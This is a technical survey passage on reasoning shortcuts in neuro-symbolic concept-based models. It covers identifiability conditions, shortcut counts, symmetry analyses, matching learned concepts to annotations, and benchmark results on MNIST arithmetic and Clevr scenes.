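The equation for α is the condition for matching, while the equation for β requires the inference layer to undo the recoding and then apply the true rule. If the extractor swaps the symbols for 4 and 8, the learned table must have 9 in row 8, column 5, because 8 now stands for 4 and 4 + 5 = 9. A fixed adder would return 13. The equation for β applies to every combination of symbols, including those that never occur in training.

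A model with the intended semantics gives the correct label for every combination of true concepts, but other models can too. For example, an extractor that reduces each digit to its parity can give correct parity labels for all 100 pairs of digits, but it doesn't have the intended semantics because its concept map isn't invertible.

Bortolotti and colleagues define a joint reasoning shortcut as a model that reaches the highest possible likelihood without having the intended semantics. The concepts, the inference layer, or both can be wrong. For example, if a model reduces digits to parities and applies the true parity rule, only its concepts are wrong. If it classifies every digit correctly but has wrong entries for the missing pairs, only its inference layer is wrong. Both are wrong in the model that subtracts parities.

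The two definitions disagree about some relabellings. In the parity task with a fixed rule, swapping the symbols 0 and 2 produces a reasoning shortcut under the 2023 definition, because the concepts differ from the true ones. But the parity rule gives the same result after the swap, so the model satisfies both equations for the intended semantics. Of the 31 shortcuts for the digits 0 to 3, seven are relabellings of this kind, and only the other 24 destroy information that matching would need.

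### When ruling out deterministic shortcuts is enough

Counting covers only deterministic maps, and there are infinitely many non-deterministic ones. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that, under three premises, a task with no deterministic joint shortcuts has no joint shortcuts of any kind. Every model that reaches the highest likelihood then has the intended semantics.

One premise is that the input determines the concepts. If some handwritten digits could equally well be a 4 or a 9, no function of the image could recover which digit the writer meant, so the identity would not be an attainable concept map. The earlier example of a medical test with false negatives also violates this premise.

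The concepts must also determine the label. Suppose a concept has three values, for which the label is 1 with probability 0, 0.4 and 1. No deterministic map can merge these values, because they lead to different label probabilities. But an extractor can represent the middle value by giving probability 0.6 to the first symbol and 0.4 to the third. The label is then still 1 with probability 0.4, although the extractor never uses the middle symbol. This task has a shortcut that mixes symbols, but no deterministic shortcut.

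The remaining premise, extremality, concerns the inference layer. If the extractor divides its probability between two combinations of symbols that lead to different labels, the inference layer must give its most probable label a lower probability than it would for at least one of the two combinations alone. A layer that averages over the possibilities meets this requirement. If the extractor gives probability 0.9 to (4, 5) and 0.1 to (4, 6), such a layer gives the sum 9 a probability of 0.9. A layer that used only the most probable combination would give 9 a probability of 1, so the extractor could keep a tenth of its probability on the wrong symbols without penalty.

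In the paper's February 2025 version, the formula for extremality allows the certainty to stay the same, but the proof requires it to fall. The layer that uses only the most probable combination satisfies the printed formula but not this stricter condition. Bortolotti and colleagues show that layers based on probabilistic logic meet the stricter condition. They also prove it for a linear layer followed by the usual conversion to probabilities, if the weights give each combination of symbols one clearly dominant label. With other weights, such a layer may or may not meet the condition.

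The proof starts from the fact that a perfect model must give every correct label a probability of 1, so its inference layer must be deterministic. Suppose the concept map is a mixture of a map that fits the labels and another that gives a wrong label for some training combination g. Then the model is not optimal. If the extractor uses the wrong map for some images of g and the right one for the others, some images get the wrong label. If it divides its probability within a single image, extremality keeps the probability of the correct label below 1.

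Having no deterministic joint shortcuts is a strong requirement. If the extractor can be any function of the whole input and the inference layer can be any table, no task with two or more concepts meets it, because any invertible map on the combinations of concepts will fit as long as the table undoes it. One example is the earlier extractor that outputs the left digit and the last digit of the sum. Only a restriction on the model or additional supervision can exclude this solution. In the sum task, reading each image separately excludes it, because the second symbol then cannot depend on the left digit.

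The theorem describes models at the optimum. It does not bound how far the concepts learned by a model with 98 percent accuracy may be from the true ones.

### Counting joint shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues counted the shortcuts in small versions of the parity task using software that counts or estimates the solutions to logical constraints. Their counts assume that all pairs of digits occur and that the model processes the two digits separately. For N = 4, they report 63 shortcuts for a fixed rule and about 111,000 joint shortcuts for a learned table.

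The appendix describes the digits as running from 0 to N, but the numbers fit a task with N digits, here 0 to 3, in which the model may also swap the two positions. Allowing the swap doubles the number of permitted maps from 32 to 64, and removing the true solution leaves 63.

The large number of joint shortcuts comes mostly from table entries that the model never uses. Twelve concept maps use one symbol for both even digits and another for both odd digits. Each uses only 4 of the 16 entries, and the other 12 can be filled in 2¹² = 4,096 ways without affecting any prediction. These maps account for 12 × 4,096 × 2 = 98,304 joint shortcuts. Maps that use three symbols contribute another 12,288, for a total of 110,592.

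When Bortolotti and colleagues treat tables that differ only in unused entries as the same, their estimate falls from 111,000 to about 127, close to the exact value of 120 from the hand count. This is the fairer number to compare with the 63 shortcuts under a fixed rule. Learning the rule then roughly doubles the number of shortcuts in this case, rather than multiplying it by more than a thousand. For N = 8, counted the same way, the estimates are about 262,000 shortcuts with a fixed rule and 4.2 million with a learned one.

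Bortolotti and colleagues also subtract different solutions in the two counts. For a fixed rule, they subtract only the exact solution, so 15 of the 63 shortcuts merely relabel values or swap positions, and the other 48 merge digits. For a learned table, they subtract every model with the intended semantics, so all 120 joint shortcuts merge digits.

### Symmetries of the rules

Shortcuts often come from symmetries in a rule. If the rule treats two symbols alike, exchanging them doesn't change any label. Takemura and colleagues use this idea to study fixed rules. They treat each class of image as an unknown whose symbol must satisfy a set of constraints, and call the constraints shortcut-free if the intended assignment is the only solution.

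In one of their examples, the digits are 0 to 3 and training includes only the pairs (0, 3) and (1, 2), which both sum to 3. Eight one-to-one assignments of symbols to digits fit these sums. The digits 0 and 3 can receive the symbols (0, 3), (3, 0), (1, 2) or (2, 1), and in each case the other two digits can receive the remaining symbols in either order. A single annotation of the digit 1 leaves 2 of the 8 assignments, because it also determines the symbol for 2. An annotation of the digit 0 then determines the symbols for both 0 and 3.

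Takemura and colleagues define an automorphism as a permutation of the symbols that turns every solution into another solution. They prove that if a task has no shortcuts, exchanging two symbols never turns one solution into another. Their counterexample shows that a task can meet this condition and still have a shortcut. Suppose the only constraints on three classes of image are that the second symbol is one more than the first and the third is one more than the second, with 0 following 2. The solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Exchanging two symbols always breaks a constraint, but replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 turns each solution into the next.

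All of these alternatives are one-to-one, so each is a relabelling of the intended map and matching can recover the names. The two alternatives in MNIST-Half give two digits the same symbol, so no permutation of symbols can turn the intended map into either of them. If we considered only one-to-one solutions, we would conclude that MNIST-Half has no shortcuts, although a network without that restriction can merge its digits.

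Takemura and colleagues report both counts for eight benchmark tasks. In MNIST-EvenOdd, they found 35 alternative solutions, of which 34 merge digits and only one is one-to-one. Requiring one-to-one maps eliminated all alternatives in two of the eight tasks. In two driving benchmarks, at least 10,000 alternatives remained, which was the search's limit. However, the researchers represented the driving rules with a few synthetic examples, so full training sets might exclude many of these alternatives.

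In the preprint *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) objects that this definition of an automorphism applies the same permutation to every concept, which makes little sense if one concept is a colour and another a shape. In one benchmark, two objects must have the same colour, shape and material. There are two colours, three shapes and two materials, so 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations of values satisfy the rule. When all the concepts had to share one list of three numbered values, 60 of the 66 pairs of solutions were not connected by any automorphism, and which values counted as interchangeable depended on their order in a configuration file. If each concept has its own permutation, automorphisms connect all 12 solutions. Xu doesn't claim that the counts published by Takemura and colleagues are wrong, because their paper doesn't specify how they encoded this benchmark.

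The solutions in Xu's analysis are combinations of concept values for a single example, not maps for a whole dataset. For two digits with a known product, the solutions are all the pairs with that product. If the product is 12, they are (2, 6), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 2), and permuting the values of the left digit and those of the right digit can turn any of these pairs into any other. If the product is 0, there are 19 solutions in three groups: (0, 0), the pairs with only the left digit 0, and the pairs with only the right digit 0. Permutations that preserve the full set of solutions cannot turn a pair from one group into a pair from another, because they would have to map 0 to a different digit, and 0 is the only value that makes the product 0 regardless of the other digit.

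When two digits are multiplied and the left one is 0, the label gives no information about the right digit, because it is 0 for (0, 4), (0, 7) and every other such pair. Whether this makes the whole concept map ambiguous depends on the other examples. If every digit also occurs in a pair with itself, a fixed multiplication rule requires α(a)² = a², so the only permitted map is again the identity. But if 7 occurs in training only next to a 0, and the extractor reads 0 correctly, it can read the 7 as any digit, including one that already stands for another class.

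Xu trained standard models on arithmetic tasks with MNIST digits, using ten random seeds per task, and looked for wrong concepts that still satisfied the rule. All 94 cases occurred at the one target value affected by the multiplicative zero, and none at the 48 target values where automorphisms connect all solutions. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all the errors moved with it.

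Much of this pattern would appear even if the models misread digits at random. Misreading the 4 in 3 × 4 changes the product, but misreading the 4 in 0 × 4 does not, so random errors also go unnoticed mainly when the product is 0. Xu tested this by simulating independent errors at each model's own error rates. The simulated errors were concentrated at the same target value, with 6.2 cases per seed compared with 9.4 for the trained models. The rule therefore explains where the errors occur, and training is needed to explain only the excess of about 3.2 cases per seed.

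In a second experiment, on the benchmark with the two matching objects, Xu found 20,223 errors that left the label correct. Automorphisms could account for every one, which was certain in advance because they connect all 12 solutions of the benchmark's rule. The result confirms that the calculation is consistent but adds no evidence about how networks learn.

About 70 percent of the 94 errors in the arithmetic experiment also stayed within one group of connected solutions. Reading (0, 4) as (0, 7) is an example, because exchanging 4 and 7 preserves every solution for the product 0. But this symmetry doesn't hold for every product, since the same exchange turns 1 × 4 into 1 × 7. A model that usually reads 4 correctly and misreads it only next to a 0 has not relabelled its concepts, so renaming its symbols will not correct the error.

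## What matching to annotations can and cannot recover

If a trained extractor exactly meets the condition for matching, each learned concept is a relabelled copy of one true concept, Cᵢ = hᵢ(G_π(i)), and only the permutation π and the codes hᵢ are unknown. Bortolotti and colleagues claim that Hungarian matching recovers both. For discrete concepts, the confusion matrices alone are enough to prove this claim.

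### Reading the pairing from the tables

The proof uses the same score as the digit example, the share of examples in the matched cells of the table. A learned concept and its true partner have a score of 1 because the code hᵢ maps each true value to a different symbol, so the table has a single filled cell for each value.

Now take the table of Cᵢ against some other true concept, G_j. A score of 1 would mean that a one-to-one code σ gives Cᵢ = σ(G_j) in every example. Since Cᵢ is also hᵢ(G_π(i)), it would follow that

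G_π(i) = hᵢ⁻¹(σ(G_j)),

so each of these two true concepts would determine the other. If no two true concepts are copies of each other in this sense, every wrong pair scores less than 1. With k concepts, the correct assignment has a total of k, all other assignments have a lower total, and the algorithm must return π. The filled cells in the matched tables then give the codes.

The true concepts don't have to be independent for matching to work. If two yes-or-no concepts agree in 95 percent of images, the correct assignment has a total score of 2 and the wrong one has 1.9. But the annotated images must include at least one in which the two concepts differ. A random sample of 59 images has a 95 percent chance of including one.

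Matching cannot tell two concepts apart if their annotations are identical throughout the data. In a collection of dashcam videos where the wipers run exactly when it rains, "rain" and "wipers on" fit the same learned variable equally well. More annotations from this collection won't help, but a video of wipers running on a dry day would.

### How many labels this takes

To read off a code for ten digits, we need to see each digit at least once. If m digits are still missing and all ten are equally common, the next random label shows a new digit with probability m/10, so we wait 10/m labels for it on average. Adding these waiting times for m = 10 down to 1 gives

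10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29.3 labels.

About 19 are enough if we assign the last symbol by elimination. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing all ten digits, we need 51.

Random sampling wastes labels here, because we can run the extractor on every image before anyone annotates it. If we pick one image for each symbol, ten labels are enough.

Real extractors make mistakes, so relying on one label per symbol is risky. Suppose 90 percent of the images assigned to each symbol show the same digit. If we annotate five images per symbol and name the symbol by majority vote, the chance of misnaming at least one of the ten symbols is at most 8.6 percent. With nine images per symbol, it is at most 0.9 percent.

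This rapid improvement is typical of semi-supervised learning, which combines many unlabelled examples with a few labelled ones. The survey *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes the simplest case, where unlabelled data determine two groups exactly and labels are needed only to tell which group is which. The error then approaches its minimum exponentially fast as the number of labels grows.

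Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, extend the analysis to K classes and to groups that only roughly agree with the classes. They show that the number of labels needed grows like K log K, as it does for seeing every digit once. Their guarantee for majority voting depends on a gap Δ. For each group, one takes the share of examples from the intended class and subtracts the share from the next most common class. Δ is the smallest of these differences. If all groups are equally common, the vote names every group correctly with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of random labels n satisfies

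n ≥ K log(K/δ) (1 + 18/Δ²).

For ten groups, a gap of 0.8 and a 5 percent risk of failure, the formula gives about 1,500 labels. That is far more than the 90 in the example with nine images per symbol, because the formula has to cover much less favourable cases and its constants are larger than necessary. It is more useful for seeing what makes naming hard than for estimating how many labels are needed. Reducing the gap to 0.2, for example, raises the number to about 24,000. If two classes share a group equally, the gap is 0 and the guarantee no longer applies.

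Dan and colleagues also study a maximum likelihood estimator, which accounts for how well each example fits each group instead of giving every example one vote. In their experiments, it did much better than majority voting when the groups overlapped.

### Aligning continuous concepts

For a continuous concept, the labels have to determine both which learned dimension matches the concept and the function that relates the two. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) prove how many labels are enough, assuming that an encoder trained without concept labels has already identified the concepts up to permutation and element-wise maps.

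For each human concept, the method fits a regression on all the learned variables at once. Each learned variable contributes p features, such as the pieces of a spline curve, and so has a block of p coefficients. The group lasso penalizes the size of each block, which pushes the blocks of irrelevant variables towards zero. The size of a block is the score for that learned variable and human concept, and a matching step turns the scores into a permutation.

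Let d be the number of concepts, σ the standard deviation of the noise in the annotations and δ the allowed probability of failure. The theorem guarantees an error of at most E in every block if

n ≥ 64c²σ² (p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E².

The permutation is correct if E is less than half the size of each relevant block. The required number of labels depends on the number of concepts only through a logarithm. With one feature per variable and a 5 percent risk of failure, going from 10 concepts to 1,000 raises it by less than 80 percent.

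The theorem sets a strict limit on correlations between the features of different learned variables. They must be at most 1/(14a) for some a greater than 1, which means less than about 0.07. The constant c equals 1 + 24/(7(a − 1)), so for a = 2, the limit on the correlations is 0.036 and c is 4.4. With ten concepts, a true coefficient of 1 and noise of 0.1, the formula gives about 2,500 labels. In simulations, the method worked with few labels and much stronger correlations, and Fokkema and colleagues suggest that the theory could be improved.

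They also compared their method with concept bottleneck models, which learn the concepts directly from annotated inputs. The task was a yes-or-no question whose answer depends on some of the concepts. On a simulated dataset with ten latent variables, the simplest version of their method reached 77 percent accuracy with 20 annotated examples, compared with 60 percent for a standard concept bottleneck model. With 10,000 examples, the bottleneck model reached 88 percent and their best version reached 86 percent. On computer-drawn images of objects, their method was more accurate throughout, with 74 percent against 57 percent for 20 examples and 83 percent against 78 percent for 10,000.

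The advantage with few labels comes from the encoder, which had already separated the variables using unlabelled data. Imperfect separation would explain the reversal on the first dataset, since extra labels can correct a model trained directly on them but not a fixed encoder. The theorem doesn't cover digits or other discrete concepts. Fokkema and colleagues tested a variant for yes-or-no concepts but didn't prove a guarantee for it, and they note that most current methods for finding causal latent variables can't identify discrete ones that depend on each other.

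### A ceiling for merged concepts

All these results assume that different true values lead to different learned values. Training on labels often allows different true values to share one learned value, which limits how well any later method can recover the concepts from the learned values.

Let p(g, c) be the probability that an example has the true value g and the learned value c. A decoder is any rule that receives c and returns a guess d(c). It is correct with probability

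Σ_c p(d(c), c) ≤ Σ_c max_g p(g, c).

The inequality holds because the decoder gives only one answer for each c, and it is right most often when that answer is the most common true value for that c. Guessing at random can't do better, since a random decoder's accuracy is an average over decoders that don't guess at random. So no method that sees only C, including matching, can exceed the right-hand side, and a decoder that always picks the most common true value for each c reaches it.

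An extractor that reduces ten equally likely digits to their parity uses two symbols, each covering five digits. Matching can assign each symbol only one digit, so accuracy is at most 0.1 + 0.1, or 20 percent. A random digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Knowing its parity still leaves five equally likely digits, so the extractor keeps 1 bit and loses log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

One-to-one matching achieves the highest possible accuracy in this case. It assigns one symbol to an even digit and the other to an odd digit, which is correct for a fifth of the images. Neither a better algorithm nor more annotations would improve on this. Using the model's prediction would not help either, because the inference layer computes it from the same two symbols.

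These symbols still have accurate names, "even" and "odd". If the annotators had recorded parity instead of digits, the matching score would have been 1. Merging therefore destroys information relative to a particular list of true concepts, and matching can find the right name only if the list includes it.

The loss can also be small. If only 4 and 7 share a symbol, the maximum accuracy is 90 percent, because the other eight digits are read perfectly and only 4 and 7 can't be told apart.

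Marconato and colleagues describe a measure of merging called concept collapse. If an extractor has m possible values and outputs p of them on the annotated data, its collapse is 1 − p/m. The parity extractor uses two of ten symbols, so its collapse is 0.8. Shuffled symbols give a collapse of 0, which is correct for a measure meant to detect only merging. But the measure counts a symbol as used even if it occurs once. An extractor that outputs "4" for every 4 and every 7, except for a single "7", also has a collapse of 0. The accuracy ceiling takes frequencies into account, so it would still be close to 90 percent.

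The ceiling depends on what the decoder receives. An extractor normally outputs probabilities, but so far we have used only the most probable symbol. Suppose a parity extractor gives its "even" symbol a probability of about 0.97 for most 2s and 0.99 for most 4s. A decoder that receives these probabilities can exceed 20 percent, because they help distinguish 2s from 4s and the symbol alone does not. To find its ceiling, we would have to apply the formula to the probabilities instead of the symbols.

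### Concepts that matching misses although the information is there

One-to-one matching can also fail when the learned concepts have lost no information. The table compares a merged concept with three other cases. The last column gives the accuracy of the best decoder that uses all the learned concepts together.

| Kind of failure | Example | One-to-one matching | Best joint decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
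| Merged | A digit reduced to its parity | 20% | 20% |
| Entangled | C₁ = G₁ and C₂ = G₁ XOR G₂ | 100% for G₁, 50% for G₂ | 100% for both |
| Split | A digit written as four yes-or-no variables | 20% | 100% |
| Context-dependent | Left and right digits swapped when strokes are thick | 55% for each digit | 55% for each digit |

In the entangled example, G₁ and G₂ are independent fair coin flips, and C₂ is their XOR, so it is 1 when they differ. Whatever the value of G₂, there is a 50 percent chance that G₁ differs from it, so C₂ is independent of G₂. By the same reasoning, C₂ is independent of G₁. Any score that compares C₂ with one true concept at a time, such as correlation, agreement or mutual information, therefore shows no relationship. Yet G₂ is 1 exactly when C₁ and C₂ differ, so a decoder that uses both C₁ and C₂ recovers both true concepts without error.

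If the coin flips are biased, the same code can look much better than it is. When G₁ is 1 in only a tenth of images, C₂ agrees with G₂ in the other nine tenths, so C₂ gets G₂'s name with a matching score of 0.9, even though the two differ in every image where G₁ is 1.

Entanglement also matters when someone corrects a model by hand. If the learned values are (0, 0), both true concepts are 0. Changing only C₁ to 1 gives (1, 0), which means both true concepts are 1, so someone who meant to correct one concept has changed two.

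Marconato and colleagues note that preventing collapse makes it possible to rename concepts after training. The XOR example shows that this is not enough by itself, because the extractor merges nothing and still no name on the list is correct for C₂. Marconato and colleagues treat entanglement as a separate problem and recommend architectures that process different objects separately.

A concept split across several variables is easier to repair. For example, four yes-or-no variables can represent a digit in binary, so that 5 becomes 0101. All four together determine the digit, but one-to-one matching pairs it with only one of them, whose two values can be matched to at most two digits. Matching groups of variables with concepts solves this, provided that we know which variables belong together. Fokkema and colleagues extend their theorem to such groups. In their experiment with images of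 objects, the encoder spread properties such as position, rotation and colour over 32 numbers. They used a separate regression for each number to find which property it belonged to, and then aligned whole groups.

An extractor can also split one value of a concept into several symbols, for example by using one symbol for a 4 with an open top and another for a 4 with a closed top. If every digit has two equally common symbols, one-to-one matching uses ten of the twenty symbols and is right for half the images. Naming each symbol after its most common digit, and allowing two symbols to share a name, raises accuracy to 100 percent. This rule needs to be tested on new examples, because if every image had its own symbol, the rule would be perfect on the annotated set and useless on a new image.

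In the context-dependent example, suppose that half the images have thick strokes. The learned pair (4, 5) can then come from a thin-stroked image of 4 and 5 or a thick-stroked image of 5 and 4, and the learned concepts don't record the thickness. This doesn't matter for the tenth of pairs in which both digits are the same. For the other pairs, any decoder has to guess the order, so its accuracy for each digit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 percent. Both assignments have the same total score, so matching picks one arbitrarily.

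If someone also annotates stroke thickness, we can make separate tables for thin and thick images, and each set of tables gives a perfect match. This multiplies the number of labels by the number of contexts, and someone must first suspect which context matters.

The XOR code also changes with context. C₂ equals G₂ when G₁ is 0 and the reverse of G₂ when G₁ is 1. But here C₁ records G₁, so a joint decoder can undo the change. For both kinds of failure, a joint decoder can therefore recover the true concepts exactly when different combinations of them always produce different combinations of learned concepts.

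### A "red light" that includes pedestrians

A merged concept can get a convincing name. In the driving example, the "red light" variable also turns on for pedestrians, and the "pedestrian" variable never turns on. Suppose 30 percent of images contain a red light and, independently, 10 percent contain a pedestrian.

| True situation | Share of images | "Red light" variable | "Pedestrian" variable |
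|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63% | off | off |
| Red light only | 27% | on | off |
| Pedestrian only | 7% | on | off |
| Both | 3% | on | off |

The "red light" variable disagrees with the red light annotation only in the third row, so it is 93 percent accurate. The "pedestrian" variable is right whenever there is no pedestrian, so it is 90 percent accurate even though it never detects one. With the assignment swapped, the "red light" variable is 73 percent accurate for pedestrians, and the "pedestrian" variable is 70 percent accurate for red lights. Matching therefore confirms the programmer's names by a wide margin.

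These names are wrong in the cases that matter. Whenever a pedestrian is on the road and the light isn't red, the first variable falsely indicates a red light and the second fails to indicate the pedestrian.

A better decoder can't find the pedestrians, because "no pedestrian" is the best guess even when the "red light" variable is on. The probability of a pedestrian is then 0.10/0.37, or 27 percent. A decoder can get both concepts right at most 90 percent of the time (0.63 + 0.27), and it reaches that limit by never reporting a pedestrian. The variable contains some information about pedestrians, since there are none when it is off, but it can't distinguish the last three rows of the table.

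The "red light" variable is both entangled, because it depends on two true concepts, and merged, because three situations produce the same output. In the XOR example, the other learned variable provides the information needed to separate the situations. Here the other variable is constant, so the three situations cannot be told apart.

We can still use annotations to find the problem by tabulating the variable against all four combinations of the true concepts. An error rate of 7 percent could be ordinary noise, such as red lights hidden behind a lorry, but the table shows that the variable is wrong in every image with only a pedestrian and in no others. A random sample of 42 images has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such image, although we need several to rule out a coincidence. We can then infer the accurate name, "red light or pedestrian", from the table.

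### Fitting a richer decoder, or starting again from the image

One could object that one-to-one matching is unnecessary, since a neural network can learn to predict the true concepts from all the learned ones together. This solves the XOR example and handles split concepts. If the learned concepts have lost information, the network can use the original image, which still shows the pedestrian.

Both methods can produce accurate concepts, but they do so by training a new predictor on concept annotations. This is concept supervision, so it has the drawbacks that matching was meant to avoid.

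Matching needs few labels because it chooses among few possible maps. If there are ten independent yes-or-no concepts, each present in half the images, and the extractor meets the condition for matching, then twelve random images annotated for all ten concepts determine the order and the codes with a probability of about 98 percent. A decoder that allows for any invertible map has to learn what each of the 1,024 combinations stands for, and seeing them all takes about 7,700 random images on average. A decoder with a simpler form would need fewer labels, but only by assuming something about how the extractor mixed the concepts.

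Starting from the image leads to the same difficulty. Marconato and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, concept supervision has to cover every combination of concepts, because a flexible extractor can fit the annotated combinations and get the others wrong. Processing objects separately avoids much of this annotation, since a label for a 4 then applies whatever digit is next to it. They also discuss using large pretrained models as annotators, which is cheaper, but these models make mistakes even on basic concepts.

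The MNIST-Half task shows how matching to annotations can fail when some digit combinations are missing. In one of its shortcuts, the extractor maps 2 to 3, 3 to 2 and 4 to 3, so it merges 2 and 4. The four training pairs, (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 3) and (2, 4), become (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 3). These outputs are all different, so a decoder trained on annotated pairs of these kinds recovers every digit. It uses position to tell 2 from 4, decoding a 3 on the left as 2 and a 3 on the right as 4. Given two images of a 2, the extractor outputs (3, 3) and the decoder incorrectly returns (2, 4).

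Even a decoder that works for all combinations reveals less about the original model than a successful match does. Suppose the concept map α is invertible and a decoder undoes it. Rewriting the inference layer in terms of the decoded concepts then gives β(α(g)). For a model that fits all its labels, this equals the true rule β\*(g), whatever α is. The rewritten model will therefore appear to reason correctly about the true concepts, but this shows only that its labels are correct.

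For two yes-or-no concepts, a joint decoder can undo all 24 invertible maps, but matching succeeds only for the 8 that keep the concepts separate. Because of this restriction, a perfect match is informative about the individual variables, and so about an explanation that mentions one of them.

A predictor trained on the raw image has an even weaker connection to the original model. Engineers could train a detector that finds nearly every pedestrian in the dashcam images, but this would show only that pedestrians are visible in the images. The original car would still brake for them because its "red light" variable is on, and its stated reason would still be "red light". Replacing the car's concept extractor with the new detector might well make the car safer, but the result would be a different model, which learned its concepts from annotations and would have to be tested separately.

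## What trained models learn, and which remedies help

Training may find the right concepts even when a task permits millions of wrong concept maps. To test this, Bortolotti and colleagues trained several kinds of concept-based model on final labels alone, then compared the learned concepts with annotations not used in training.

### The models and the scores

Of the six models tested, only DeepProbLog is given a rule. It computes a probability for every combination of concepts and adds up the probabilities of those that lead to the same label. The other five learn the inference layer as well as the concepts. In the digit tasks, the concept bottleneck model's inference layer has weights for every combination of two digits. Developers usually train such models with annotated concepts, but here there were none. Deep Symbolic Learning is the system with the scrambled addition table. The researchers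 also built a probabilistic variant of it and an ensemble of several extractors that share one learned table. In the self-explaining neural network, a second network sets the weight of each concept separately for every image, so no fixed rule leads from concepts to labels.

The data came from rsbench, a collection of tasks for studying reasoning shortcuts that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. rsbench also includes measures of concept quality and a program that counts a task's shortcuts before anyone trains a model. The sum and parity tasks had 42,000 training and 6,000 test examples, and every pair of digits occurred in both sets. All models read the two images separately with the same extractor. The scores below are averages over five random seeds.

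Labels and concepts each get an F1 score. For each digit, precision P is the share of images assigned to the digit that really show it, and recall R is the share of the digit's images that the extractor assigns to it. The digit's F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), and the concept score is the average over the ten digits. Before scoring the concepts, the researchers aligned the symbols with the digits by Hungarian matching. To score a learned inference layer, they translated all 100 pairs of true digits into the matched symbols, fed them to the layer and checked its output labels.

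Merging was measured with the collapse score from rsbench, 1 − p/m. For single digits, this is the share of the ten symbols that the extractor never outputs on the test data.

### Sums

When all pairs occur and the extractor reads each image separately, the only concepts consistent with the sums are relabellings of the digits. Most of the models learned such a relabelling. The concept bottleneck scored 0.98 on labels, 0.99 on concepts and 1.00 on the inference layer. Deep Symbolic Learning scored 0.96, 0.98 and 1.00. No model had a collapse above 0.01.

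The self-explaining network did worse, scoring 0.97 on labels but only 0.80 on concepts. (According to the paper's text, every model except the ensemble scored 0.90 or higher on concepts, but its own table contradicts this.) The self-explaining network doesn't meet the conditions of the identifiability theorem. Its weights depend on the image, so it can get the label right even when the concepts are wrong.

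The bottleneck's result also depended on a small term in its training objective that rewards using all the symbols. The researchers added this term because it made the model easier to fit. Without it, the label score stayed at 0.98, but the concept score fell to 0.74 and the inference layer's score to 0.37. The theorem covers only perfectly fitted models that satisfy extremality, so a task without shortcuts doesn't guarantee that a nearly optimal model will learn the intended concepts. In one trained bottleneck that the researchers checked, 95 percent of the relevant pairs of digit combinations satisfied extremality, and the others violated it by at most 0.0014.

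### Parity

With parity labels, five of the six models predicted at least 94 percent of the labels correctly, but none learned the digits. The last column of the table, one minus the collapse, is the highest accuracy that one-to-one matching can reach with the symbols in use if all digits are equally common.

| Model | Label score | Concept score | Collapse | Concept accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
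|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rule given) | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Its probabilistic variant | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Ensemble | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

The numbers for Deep Symbolic Learning are what we would expect from an extractor that reduces every digit to its parity. Matching names each of its two symbols after one digit, with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so these two digits have an F1 score of 0.33 each. The other eight digits score 0, and the average is 0.07. The accuracy of 0.20 and the collapse of 0.80 also match the values for this kind of merging. (The variant's accuracy can be slightly higher because digits in MNIST are not exactly equally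 common.)

Merging also explains why the learned table seems no better than guessing. An extractor with two symbols uses only 4 of the table's 100 entries. If those 4 are right and the other 96 are right half the time by chance, the table is right for 4 + 48 = 52 percent of the combinations. The measured accuracy for Deep Symbolic Learning was 51 percent. Most of this score therefore comes from entries that training never adjusted.

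The bottleneck's label score averages 0.90 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.18. This is consistent with four nearly perfect runs and one near chance, so a single failed run could explain the low average.

Giving DeepProbLog the right rule helped only partly. It used six or seven symbols on average and identified 47 percent of the digits. With that many symbols, it could have reached about 64 percent if it had always given the same digit the same symbol. The difference suggests that it used some symbols rarely or gave the same digit different symbols in different images.

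Merging explains almost none of the self-explaining network's errors. The network used practically all its symbols, yet matching still gave half of the images the wrong digit. Each symbol must therefore cover images of several digits, or images of one digit must be spread over several symbols. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that the flexible inference layer removes the pressure to simplify the concepts, and an appendix mentions the model's reconstruction penalty as another possible reason. Either way, low collapse does not show that the symbols stand for digits.

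### Rendered scenes and dashcam images

Clevr is a dataset of computer-drawn scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. Bortolotti and colleagues used scenes with two to four objects and cut out each object with an object detector so that the extractor could process it separately. Each object has one of eight colours, three shapes, two materials and two sizes, which gives 96 kinds of object. The scenes belong to three classes. The first has a large cube and a large cylinder, the second a small metal cube and a small sphere, and the third a large blue sphere and a small yellow one.

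All three reported models scored 0.99 on labels. On concepts, DeepProbLog scored 0.25 with a collapse of 0.57, the probabilistic variant scored 0.22 with a collapse of 0.57, and the bottleneck model scored 0.19 with a collapse of 0.35.

Such results are unsurprising given the class rules. The only colours in these rules are blue and yellow, so a model can treat the other six as one colour without changing any label. This alone reduces the 96 kinds of object to 36. Colour also matters only for spheres, and material only for small cubes.

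The two models that learned the inference layer scored 0.01 on a test of 100 random combinations of concepts, sampled because scenes with two to four objects allow almost 86 million. Most of the sampled combinations are unlike anything in the 6,000 training scenes, so the score shows that the learned rule fails on unfamiliar scenes but doesn't measure how well it works on familiar ones.

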